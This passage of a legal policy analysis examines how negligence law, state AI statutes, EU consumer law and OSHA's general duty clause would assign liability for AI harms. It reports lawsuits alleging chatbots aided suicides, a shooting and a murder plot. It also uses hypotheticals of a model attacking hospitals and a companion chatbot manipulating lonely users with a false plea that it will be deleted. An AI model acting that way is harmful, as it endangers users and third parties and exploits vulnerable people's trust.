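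These rights would help if the program had recorded her qualifications wrongly, but they are less useful against discrimination that shows up only in the overall figures. The reviewer looks at one application and may honestly conclude that a candidate with no career gap was slightly better. The woman would not learn from the notices that the program selects men twice as often as women, and the new law no longer requires the hospital group to find out.

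Discrimination law therefore has to cover what the repealed duty covered. The new law helps in limited ways. It clarifies how courts should divide fault in existing discrimination cases, according to BillTrack50, and gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts. It also voids contract terms that would make somebody else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. A software seller can no longer use such a term to make the hospital group pay for the seller's discrimination. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation of the new law.

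Weiser's office published interim draft rules in October. Privacy and consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, urged him to strengthen them. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups objected to possible conflicts with existing laws and to the short time for compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final, and complained that the state had not estimated what they would cost.

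When asked for more time, Weiser's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The statute does not require intent, but under this policy the state would be unlikely to pursue a merely careless company at first, much as in Texas. Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and does not define those words. Weiser's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to keep the promise.

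## Negligence law as the duty behind the statutes

A person harmed by a frontier AI model cannot sue its developer under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Only the state attorneys general can enforce those laws, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois's SB 315 has the same limit. The injured person has to rely on older law, chiefly negligence, which requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others. Negligence law has no list of covered activities, so it applies to railways, surgeons and chatbots. It is therefore the most likely source of the residual duty that California and New York left out of their statutes.

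### The four elements

A claimant has to prove four things, each of them more likely than not:

1. duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take care towards people in the claimant's position;
2. breach: the defendant did less than a reasonable person would have done;
3. causation: the harm would probably not have happened without the breach, and was a foreseeable result of it;
4. damage: the claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates, such as injury or damage to property.

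Birch, the imaginary developer, complied with SB 53 when it discussed a worrying score on its hacking test and then released the model. The model later attacked hospitals, and 60 patients died. If their families sued Birch for negligence in California, duty would probably be the easiest element to prove. The state's duty of ordinary care applies to everyone, and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. SB 53's finding about "due care" might also help the families, because a judge deciding whether to impose a duty could cite it as evidence of public policy.

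To show breach, the families would point out that Birch ignored a warning that a few weeks of expert testing could have explained. The deaths plainly count as damage, but causation would be harder to prove. The families might be able to trace the attack to the model through computer logs, but they would also have to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented it.

### What the savings clauses preserve

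Section 5(c) of California's SB 53 makes the Act's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". They do not "relieve any party" of those other duties and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 1424 of New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) is almost identical.

The savings clauses preserve claims for negligence and defective products, as well as the unfair competition and nuisance laws that California's attorney general is using against OpenAI. They almost entirely rule out the inference that a company that publishes a plan and follows it owes nothing more. Without these clauses, Birch could have asked a court to draw that inference by arguing that both states had considered a duty of care and decided against it, California through the veto of SB 1047 and New York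 through the repeal of the first RAISE Act.

But a savings clause preserves only the duties that other law already imposes. If a New York court decided that developers owe no duty to people whom a user attacks, section 1424 would not change the result. Section 1427 confirms that the RAISE Act creates no new private right to sue, and large developers can still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

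### Following the statute and following the industry

American courts treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow, states in section 16 that compliance "does not preclude a finding" of negligence for failing to take further precautions. For example, a railway that puts up every warning sign the law requires at a crossing may still be negligent if the crossing is so dangerous that a reasonable railway would have installed lights.

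The weight of this evidence depends on what the statute required. A detailed rule about crossing signs reflects a legislature's judgement about which signs are usually enough. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so compliance proves that Birch published a plan and kept to it, but is very weak evidence that the plan was good.

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and the violation injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. Alder, the imaginary developer that promised four weeks of outside testing and stopped after two, could face this presumption if its model later attacked a hospital and the two skipped weeks of testing would probably have revealed the danger. Birch would not, because it kept its promises. This gives companies another reason to promise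 little, although a jury may treat a weak plan as evidence of carelessness.

Copying the rest of the industry is not a complete defence either. In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges under tow. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather reports that had sent other tugs into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs at fault, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

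Under that principle, developers couldn't keep the standard of care low by all using the same weak test. But radios were cheap and everyone knew they worked, whereas the families suing Birch would need an expert to describe a better precaution that was available when Birch released the model. SB 53 makes this easier, since the families can read every large developer's published framework and compare Birch's written test with what its rivals do.

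### Four gaps in the backstop

Negligence law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, which is far too late if the first accident is a pandemic. A company that expects to pay damages does have a reason to take care beforehand, and its insurers may insist on it. But a court will seldom stop a release because the developer has been careless, and outsiders rarely know enough about an unreleased model to ask a court to step in.

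Causation is harder to prove when a third party misuses the model. A criminal's actions do not automatically excuse a company whose carelessness made the crime more likely. If a quarry leaves dynamite in an unlocked shed, it may share responsibility for the harm a thief does with it. Courts are more reluctant to hold a company liable when it is far removed from the crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, a 2001 case, New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the makers had little control over the criminals. That reasoning would help developers who let anyone download their models more than developers who run them on their own servers.

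Even if the developer owes a duty, the victims have to show that its model made the difference. Suppose an attacker working alone has a 6 per cent chance of producing a deadly pathogen, and Birch's model raises the chance to 10 per cent. Out of 100 such attackers, ten would succeed with the model and six without it. When an attack succeeds, the probability that it needed the model is therefore

(10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 40 per cent

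The model caused four of the ten successful attacks, but the victims of any one attack have to show a probability of more than 50 per cent that the model caused it, so on these figures alone they would lose every time. To win on such figures, they would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Some American courts use similar arithmetic when a disease could have come from a chemical or from something else. The victims could strengthen their case with chat logs showing that the attacker was stuck until the model helped. Birch might then reply that a rival's model would have given the same help, so better safeguards on its own model would have changed nothing.

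Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Purely financial loss is another gap. When a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses lost many of their customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If a model disabled a payment network for a week, a shop that lost only sales would probably get nothing from the developer either. The same rule could block a claim by pensioners who lost $50 million to a fraud run with a model's help, a loss too small for the frontier laws to cover.

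Finally, damages beyond a company's assets do little to deter it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". A company that thinks only about its own money will cap the loss (L) in the Hand formula at the value of its assets (A), and take a precaution if

B < P × min(L, A)

In the example of the pathogen that would cause a loss of $100 billion, reasonable care required a delay that cost $50 million and lowered the probability of that loss by one in 1,000. A developer worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so the delay saves it only $20 million in expected damages, and it has a financial reason to release the model without waiting. The threat of damages alone would justify the delay only for a developer with assets of more than $50 billion. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, though few insurers would cover a loss of $100 billion.

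### What courts have decided so far

The lawsuits against AI developers concern a much wider range of harms than the frontier laws do. Most involve harm to one or two people, far too few to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

| Case | Main allegation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida federal court | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old boy's suicide | Most claims allowed to proceed in May 2025; settlement announced in January 2026 |
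| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia state court | ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Suit by a Canadian mother, California state court | ChatGPT contributed to her daughter's suicide | Filed in June 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting, Florida federal court | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |
| Eight separate state suits against OpenAI | A variety of illegal activities | Announced on 14 October 2026 |
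| Three suits against OpenAI, San Francisco | A 15-year-old's death and harm to mental health | Announced on 16 October 2026 |
| Epilepsy death, California state court | ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing vital medication | Filed in October 2026 |
| North Carolina murder plot | ChatGPT helped a woman plan her husband's murder | Filed in November 2026 |

*Garcia* produced the most important ruling for claimants. Judge Anne Conway held that the company plausibly owed a duty of care because it had released a chatbot that created a foreseeable risk. She also let product defect claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A design defect claim focuses on whether the product was unreasonably dangerous, so the claimant may not have to prove what the company's managers knew. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output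 as speech protected by the First Amendment. The case then settled, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

In *Walters*, the radio host failed to prove breach. He sued for defamation, which required him to prove at least negligence, and argued in effect that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew could make mistakes. The judge found that he had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and that OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. The families suing Birch would also need such evidence, but they could point to a specific warning that Birch ignored.

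The Florida State University case tests whether a developer owes a duty to its user's victims. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law seldom requires people to warn others about a third party. One exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that requires a psychotherapist to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A claimant can avoid relying on such exceptions by alleging that the chatbot itself made the crime more likely. The North Carolina complaint, for example, alleges that ChatGPT fed the woman's delusions and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for the murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

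No third party complicates the epilepsy case. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents argue that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepts that comparison, it could measure the schedule for withdrawing anti-seizure drugs against what a competent doctor would have prescribed. Doctors have well-established standards for such withdrawals, whereas developers have no equally settled standards for testing whether a model can attack a hospital.

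Many of the other suits concern suicide or mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes the Canadian mother's claim as part of "mounting litigation" over self-harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the three San Francisco suits, accuses OpenAI of negligence in all of them. The state suits differ because attorneys general can act for the public without waiting for each injured person to sue. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states shared lawyers and copied long passages from one another, and that many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August.

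None of these eight sets of cases has yet produced a finding that a developer was careless. But the *Garcia* ruling and its settlement already make it hard for a company's lawyers to advise that conduct is legally safe simply because no AI statute mentions it.

### Safe harbours for companies that publish a plan

Some legislators want to limit this liability. The furthest-reaching proposal is Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which OpenAI backed. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model. The bill defined critical harm much as the first RAISE Act did, with the same minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

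The bill would have removed negligence liability for the largest disasters and kept it for smaller ones. If Birch's model attacked hospitals and 60 patients died, their families could have sued for negligence, but if 160 died, Birch would have been immune unless the families could prove intent or recklessness. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the worrying test score would have helped the families, while a company that had run only superficial tests and seen nothing worrying would have been harder to hold liable.

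The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol only had to give a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and explain "whether and how" outsiders would assess risks. A company could also qualify by complying with another state's substantially similar framework. A developer that followed its own plan under SB 53 might therefore have gained an immunity in Illinois that California's savings clause rules out.

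There is a reasonable argument for a safe harbour. It gives companies an incentive to publish and follow a plan, and it protects them from ruinous claims over crimes that they did not want and may not have been able to prevent. Damages also deter little once they exceed a company's assets, so giving up negligence claims for the largest disasters would weaken deterrence less than it might seem. But victims would lose whatever the company could have paid. A state that wants to reward good safety work could also make the protection depend on the quality of that work, which SB 3444 did not do.

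Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, saw no reason to reduce AI companies' liability. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes him citing a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting the companies. People are likely to oppose an exemption when asked only about that, and they might respond differently if they heard what the companies had to do in return.

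According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's deadline several times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which includes outside audits. SB 3444 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators pass it first.

### Federal laws that would override the states

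Congress could weaken the backstop without mentioning negligence, because federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law, and no state savings clause can prevent this. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters of pre-emption want to spare companies from complying with many different state laws, and a three-year limit would at least make Congress reconsider.

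Whether such a law would also block negligence claims depends on its exact wording. In 2002 the Supreme Court let a family sue over a boat engine without a propeller guard, although federal law displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety. In 2008 it blocked a negligence claim over a heart catheter because the federal medical device law displaced state "requirements", and the Court held that a duty under negligence law is a requirement. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the House draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". If a statute used similar wording, Birch could argue that a claim about careless testing concerns development, while the families would reply that they were suing over the model's release.

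A federal savings clause would help, but might not be enough. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. Federal law expressly preserved such claims, but the Supreme Court still blocked hers. The government had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and a ruling that every car needed an airbag would have removed that choice. A federal AI law that deliberately let developers choose their own safeguards could support the same argument. Congress could prevent this by stating that the law sets only a minimum and that state negligence law may require more.

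### Proposals for a stronger duty

Other bills would make claims easier to bring. Illinois's SB 3261, a rival to SB 3444, would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced in February, would set out claims against developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also treat a business that substantially changes an AI product as its developer. Both bills face the same January deadline as SB 3444. In Congress, a House Democrat proposed a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

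Supporters of these bills argue that developers know how their models work and victims do not, so victims should not have to reconstruct a company's internal decisions to win. Critics usually object that broader liability makes companies withhold useful products. The EU has accepted that risk in its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove carelessness. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it still excludes purely financial loss.

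These measures mainly help people after an injury, while a federal duty of care under discussion in the Senate would address prevention. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of some unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Under this duty, Birch would have to defend its written hacking test before the release, and the government could act without the families having to prove anything.

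The proposal would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the final text displaced state negligence claims too, the public would gain a regulator that could act before a catastrophe, but people harmed in more ordinary ways could lose their right to damages. The new duty would not replace that right, because it would cover only the most advanced models and catastrophic risks. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has described the talks as concerning biological and nuclear threats, which would make the duty narrower still. A clear savings clause for negligence would let the bill create the federal duty without removing the right to damages.

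The negotiators, who also include the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action in 2026 but expected "a rocky road ahead". By mid-September the senators had not published a text. Any bill that is not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

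## Evidence from older laws and from experiments

Legislatures combined general duties with specific rules long before they regulated AI. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects employees, both do this and have a long record in the courts. Researchers have also run experiments on whether people behave better under precise or vague rules, and whether they assume that anything missing from a list of bans is allowed.

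### Three tests for an unfair sales practice

*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) covers nearly everything a business does to sell to consumers, from advertising to handling cancellations. Article 5 begins by banning unfair commercial practices outright. A court can apply three tests to decide whether a practice is unfair, usually starting with the most specific.

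1. Is the practice on the blacklist in Annex I? The listed practices are unfair "in all circumstances", so the court does not ask whether they influenced anybody. One example is falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness.
2. If not, is the practice misleading or aggressive? The court asks whether it deceives or improperly pressures consumers, and whether it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
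3. If it is neither, does it fall under the general clause? A practice is still unfair if it is contrary to "professional diligence" and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. Professional diligence is roughly the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest business in that field.

The general clause is a residual duty with a standard close to reasonable care. Suppose Birch trains its companion chatbot for lonely people to plead with subscribers who try to cancel, telling them it will be deleted if they leave. The blacklist bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they do not buy, but a chatbot has neither, so Birch's lawyers could argue that the ban does not apply.

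Even if the plea differs from the blacklisted practice, a court would then move on to the second test. If Birch does not delete anything, the plea is false, and it is misleading if it would lead the average consumer to keep paying. If the plea is true, it may still be aggressive, because it exploits a lonely person's attachment. The directive gives extra protection to people whose age, infirmity or naivety makes them especially vulnerable, according to EU Monitor. If the court found the plea neither misleading nor aggressive, it would still have to ask whether an honest seller of companion chatbots would behave this way.

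A careful company can still fail the second test. An Austrian travel agency advertised certain hotels as exclusive to its customers because the hotels had promised this in their contracts, but the hotels broke the promise. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that the advertisement was unfair if it was misleading, regardless of the care the agency had taken in getting the promise.

Although the directive has these broader tests, legislators have kept adding to the blacklist. It began with 31 practices, and later additions include fake consumer reviews and, since September 2026, vague environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" that the seller cannot back up. Authorities could already challenge many of these practices as misleading, but they had to show a likely effect on the average consumer in each case, which they do not have to do for a blacklisted practice. The EU extended Article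 5 of the AI Act for a similar reason, even though other laws already covered much of what Grok's users did.

### What member states may not ban

Article 5(5) of the directive provides that the "same single list shall apply in all Member States" and that only a revision of the directive can change it. The Court of Justice had to decide whether this prevents a country from banning further practices on its own.

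Belgium prohibited nearly all combined offers, in which a customer who buys one thing gets another free or at a discount. Total Belgium, an oil company, gave members of its loyalty scheme three weeks of free breakdown assistance when they bought at least 25 litres of fuel. VTB-VAB, which sells breakdown assistance, sued. In a related case, a lingerie shop objected to a women's magazine that came with discount vouchers for other shops. In *VTB-VAB v Total Belgium and Galatea v Sanoma* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that the directive did not allow the Belgian ban, because member states may not adopt stricter rules than the directive's, even to protect consumers better.

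Austria had a similar ban on selling goods with bonuses. A newspaper there invited readers to vote for the footballer of the year on a slip printed in the paper, and offered dinner with the winner as a prize. A rival publisher asked a Vienna court for an injunction. The ban also aimed to protect small competitors and the diversity of the press, so the Austrian courts asked whether those aims could justify it, as Mondaq's *ECJ rules on application of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive to consumer promotions* explains. In *Mediaprint v Österreich* (2010), the European Court of Justice ruled that they could not. Bonuses are not on the blacklist, so a country may prohibit a bonus only after "a specific assessment" of whether it is unfair, according to the case summary by IPPT. The Court added that an offer is not unfair merely because some people buy the newspaper for the prize.

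Lexgo's *Unfair commercial practices* concludes that an unlisted practice can be unfair only under the directive's own criteria and after a case-by-case assessment. But the directive leaves member states more freedom in a few fields. In 2013, for example, the Court let Belgium keep its ban on combined offers that include a financial service, in a case about free car insurance with a new Citroën.

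Under these rulings, the negative inference limits national legislatures but does not protect companies. Belgium may not ban all combined offers, because only practices on the list may be banned outright. But a Belgian company cannot defend a particular offer by pointing out that the list omits it.

The same reasoning could strengthen the case against a Portuguese ban on AI systems that predict which tenants will stop paying rent. If the ban were struck down, the consequences would be worse than under the consumer directive, because the AI Act has no general clause that a Portuguese authority could use to challenge a particular system. The authority would have to rely on other laws.

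Because the rulings interpret the law, they would apply equally to five developers and 50,000 shops. They are not evidence of how marketing managers think about practices not on the blacklist.

### The general duty to keep a workplace safe

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), write detailed standards on matters such as guardrails and chemical exposure. The Act also has a general duty clause, which requires employers to keep their workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* calls the clause a catch-all that Congress apparently included because OSHA could not write standards for every kind of work.

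To prove a violation, OSHA must establish four elements:

1. an activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
4. a feasible way existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

OSHA can act before anyone is injured, but its *Field Operations Manual* requires inspectors to document that employees were exposed to the hazard within the previous six months. The clause also protects only a company's own employees, so OSHA could not use it against Birch for releasing a model that attacks hospitals.

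A legislature could adapt the clause to protect the public from AI, but the second element would leave a gap. The clause covers hazards that no standard mentions, but only if somebody has already recognised them. Birch's worrying score on its hacking test would show that Birch had recognised the danger of cyberattacks, and the leading developers' published safety plans would show that the industry had. If a model developed an unforeseen dangerous ability, the duty would not apply until somebody noticed it.

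Specific standards also take precedence over the clause. The OSHA letter *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause* (Fairfax, 2003) explains that the agency uses the clause only where no standard applies to the hazard. Under OSHA's regulations, an employer that follows a standard has also met its general duty for the hazard the standard covers. But an appeals court recognised in 1987 that an employer must do more if it knows a standard is too weak to protect its workers.

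Under an AI law that worked the same way, the regulator might require every developer to run a particular test of whether its models can help with biological weapons. A developer whose model passed would have met its general duty on that danger, even if a better test existed, unless it knew that the required test was inadequate. Negligence law is stricter, as was SB 1047's residual duty, because meeting the specific requirements is not enough to satisfy either.

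If specific standards override a general duty, companies know when they have done enough, but they can then treat further precautions as optional, as they can with Colorado's list of steps.

### SeaWorld's killer whales

On 24 February 2010, during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, a killer whale called Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the pool and drowned her. OSHA had no standard on working with killer whales, so it relied on the general duty clause. It wanted SeaWorld to keep its trainers behind barriers during shows or give them equivalent protection.

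In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), SeaWorld argued that working with its whales was not a recognised hazard because its training of whales and staff already controlled the danger. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument by two votes to one, relying largely on the company's own documents. SeaWorld had special rules for Tilikum, a whale that had killed a trainer at another park in 1991. Its incident reports described whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water, often without warning signs, and its managers had repeatedly urged caution.

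SeaWorld also argued that it had no fair notice of what the clause required. The court replied that the company could have anticipated the measures, because it had used similar ones after earlier incidents. After Brancheau's death, SeaWorld had stopped all swimming with the whales during shows and kept trainers away from Tilikum, which also showed that the precautions were feasible.

SeaWorld's lawyer, Eugene Scalia, argued that OSHA could not use the clause to make a company "change the very product it offers the public", as Insurance Journal (2014) reported. He compared the order to banning tackles in American football or setting speed limits for racing cars. The majority answered that shows could continue with the trainers at a safe distance. Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented and asked who should decide when a risk is too great for willing participants. In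 July 2025, OSHA proposed a rule close to his position, which would exempt dangers inseparable from some professional activities, such as sport and live entertainment. An AI developer could similarly argue that some danger is unavoidable in building very capable models, though the public, unlike the trainers, has not agreed to take the risk.

The case is good evidence that a general duty can cover conduct that no rule mentions. It is also evidence that companies and regulators may overlook the duty until somebody dies. After a whale dragged a trainer under water at SeaWorld's San Diego park in 2006, California's workplace regulator warned that only ending work in the water could guarantee safety, but it did not issue a citation. SeaWorld later argued in court that it was entitled to rely on the lack of a citation, and the court rejected that argument.

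OSHA proposed fining SeaWorld $70,000 for a "willful" violation, but an administrative judge reduced the charge to "serious" and the fine to $7,000. He noted that no specific standard existed and that OSHA had not shown that SeaWorld knew it was breaking the law. A company that breaks a precise rule has more trouble claiming ignorance. The order to protect trainers affected SeaWorld far more than the fine did, so regulators enforcing a general duty for AI would probably need a similar power to order precautions.

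The court's use of internal documents matters for AI developers because they keep far more detailed records of their products' behaviour than most employers do. If incident reports help prove that a company recognised a danger, its lawyers may advise staff to write fewer of them. The rule that industry recognition is enough limits this problem, since silence does not help a company whose rivals have already described the danger.

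### Decades of heat cases

OSHA has also relied on the clause for decades to protect workers from extreme heat, because it had no national heat standard. It did not propose one until 2024. Heat is a common and well-understood danger, and precautions such as water, shade and rest apply in many workplaces, so Kaplow's analysis would favour a rule.

The general duty clause has worked poorly for heat because OSHA has to prove the danger and the remedy again in each case. In 2012 a 60-year-old temporary worker collapsed on his first day on a roofing job in Ohio and later died. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges, threw out the citation against the roofing company in 2019. The majority found OSHA had not proved that the heat at the site was hazardous or that a further precaution would have been effective. In 2023 the commission dismissed several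 heat citations against the US Postal Service, mainly because OSHA had not proved that its proposed remedies were feasible.

When OSHA writes a specific standard, it has to show once that employers can comply. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* explains that an employer who then challenges a citation must provide evidence about why the required methods would not work. Under the general duty clause, OSHA has to show in every case that the employer could comply. General duty citations make up a very small share of the agency's total, which Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* attributes partly to the four-part test.

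California has had its own heat standard since 2005. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, calculated that from 2013 to 2017 the state's inspectors found heat violations in about 50 times as many inspections as OSHA did nationwide under the general duty clause. Some of the difference must come from California's hot summers and large farms, but those cannot explain most of it, since OSHA also covers Texas and Florida.

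An AI regulator would have an easier task in one respect, because it would supervise a handful of developers rather than millions of workplaces and could spend months of expert work on a single case. But AI developers know more than anyone else about their own models, an advantage that roofers do not have over the government on heatstroke. If a regulator had to prove that a particular safeguard was feasible before ordering it, the company would often have the best evidence. The European Commission's right to demand a model's weights and source code should therefore help it more than a larger fine would.

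### Do people assume that the unlisted is allowed?

Psychologists have tested the negative inference directly. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm with four barns, where the mice have a rule book with only two rules. One group of 40 read that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn. A second group of 40 read that mice are allowed to visit those two barns, and a third group of 40 read that mice must visit them. The researchers asked everyone about the green barn, which neither rule mentioned. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is full agreement.

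| Rules in the book | Visiting the green barn is permissible | It is forbidden | It is obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bans | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

People who had read two bans were almost certain that the green barn was allowed. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, had found the same tendency in similar experiments with 49 to 188 participants each. Even people taught a mixture of bans and permissions showed some tendency to treat an unmentioned act as allowed.

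Participants apparently assumed that whoever wrote the rules knew all of them and would have mentioned any others. One explained that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". This assumption is sensible for a teacher who knows the rules, but poor for a legislature trying to anticipate new technology. Stating in a law that its list is incomplete might therefore weaken the inference, though these experiments did not test that.

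Visiting a barn also harms nobody. In later experiments, the same two researchers found that people are less likely to infer that an unmentioned act is permitted when it could be harmful. Many of the unlisted uses of AI that worry critics are harmful, so the figure of 5.74 probably overstates how readily people would accept them.

Lawyers at a large AI developer would not make the participants' mistake, because they know about negligence law and consumer law. The finding is more relevant to the engineers who choose what to build, the managers who approve it and the customers who buy it, few of whom will read more than a summary of the bans.

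### Does a general rule help when people already have a specific one?

The barn experiments did not include a general duty. *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015) came closer to testing the combination. In its five studies, specific rules led to ethical decisions more reliably than general ones, apparently because a specific rule leaves people fewer ways to rationalise what they want to do. But specific rules had no effect on behaviour they did not explicitly cover. General rules had a weaker effect, but it depended less on the kind of behaviour.

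Combining the two kinds of rule had no additional benefit, although it should have given the advantages of both. Mulder and colleagues suggest that people may interpret the general rule in light of the specific one. For example, an employee whose company bans gifts from suppliers and also requires integrity may come to think that integrity means refusing gifts. If so, adding a general duty to a list of AI bans would make unlisted conduct unlawful but do little to make people reconsider it.

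This is the most serious experimental evidence against relying on a residual duty, but it may not apply fully to AI developers. Mulder and colleagues ruled out fear of punishment as the explanation for their main result, and that fear is one of the main reasons companies obey a duty of care. A developer's legal department would also read the general duty separately from the list of banned uses and ask what it added, so the result applies better to engineers who remember a training session on banned uses than to the lawyers who prepared it.

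Other research contradicts part of the finding. *Should Managers Provide General or Specific Ethical Guidelines to Employees* (2020) describes two experiments in which participants read about a workplace situation. Guidelines from managers made unethical behaviour less likely, and general guidelines worked better than specific ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Guidelines from a manager differ greatly from a statute that the state can enforce, so neither result should determine how to draft one.

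### Financial reporting under precise and vague standards

Experiments on accounting are closer to the situation of a large AI company, because the participants are often professionals who have applied technical rules under financial pressure. For decades, American accounting rules used several tests to decide whether to treat a lease much like a purchase, and one was whether it lasted at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life. If it did, the company had to show the debt on its balance sheet. To keep the debt off it, a manager could lease a machine with a ten-year life for seven years and five months. According to the review of earlier research in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, managers tend to use precise rules in this way, structuring transactions to suit their own incentives rather than to reflect the economic reality.

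*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. Officers who applied a less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in the way that flattered the company, and they agreed with one another more. The agreement is surprising because critics of vague duties usually expect each company to reach its own conclusion. A strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees financial reporting, reduced aggressive reporting under the precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one.

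*Effects of the Type of Accounting Standards and Motivation* reports a similar result from 96 senior accounting students. Those with a motive to report aggressively were more likely to do so under precise rules than under broad principles. Students have less experience than finance chiefs, but the agreement between the studies makes the result more credible.

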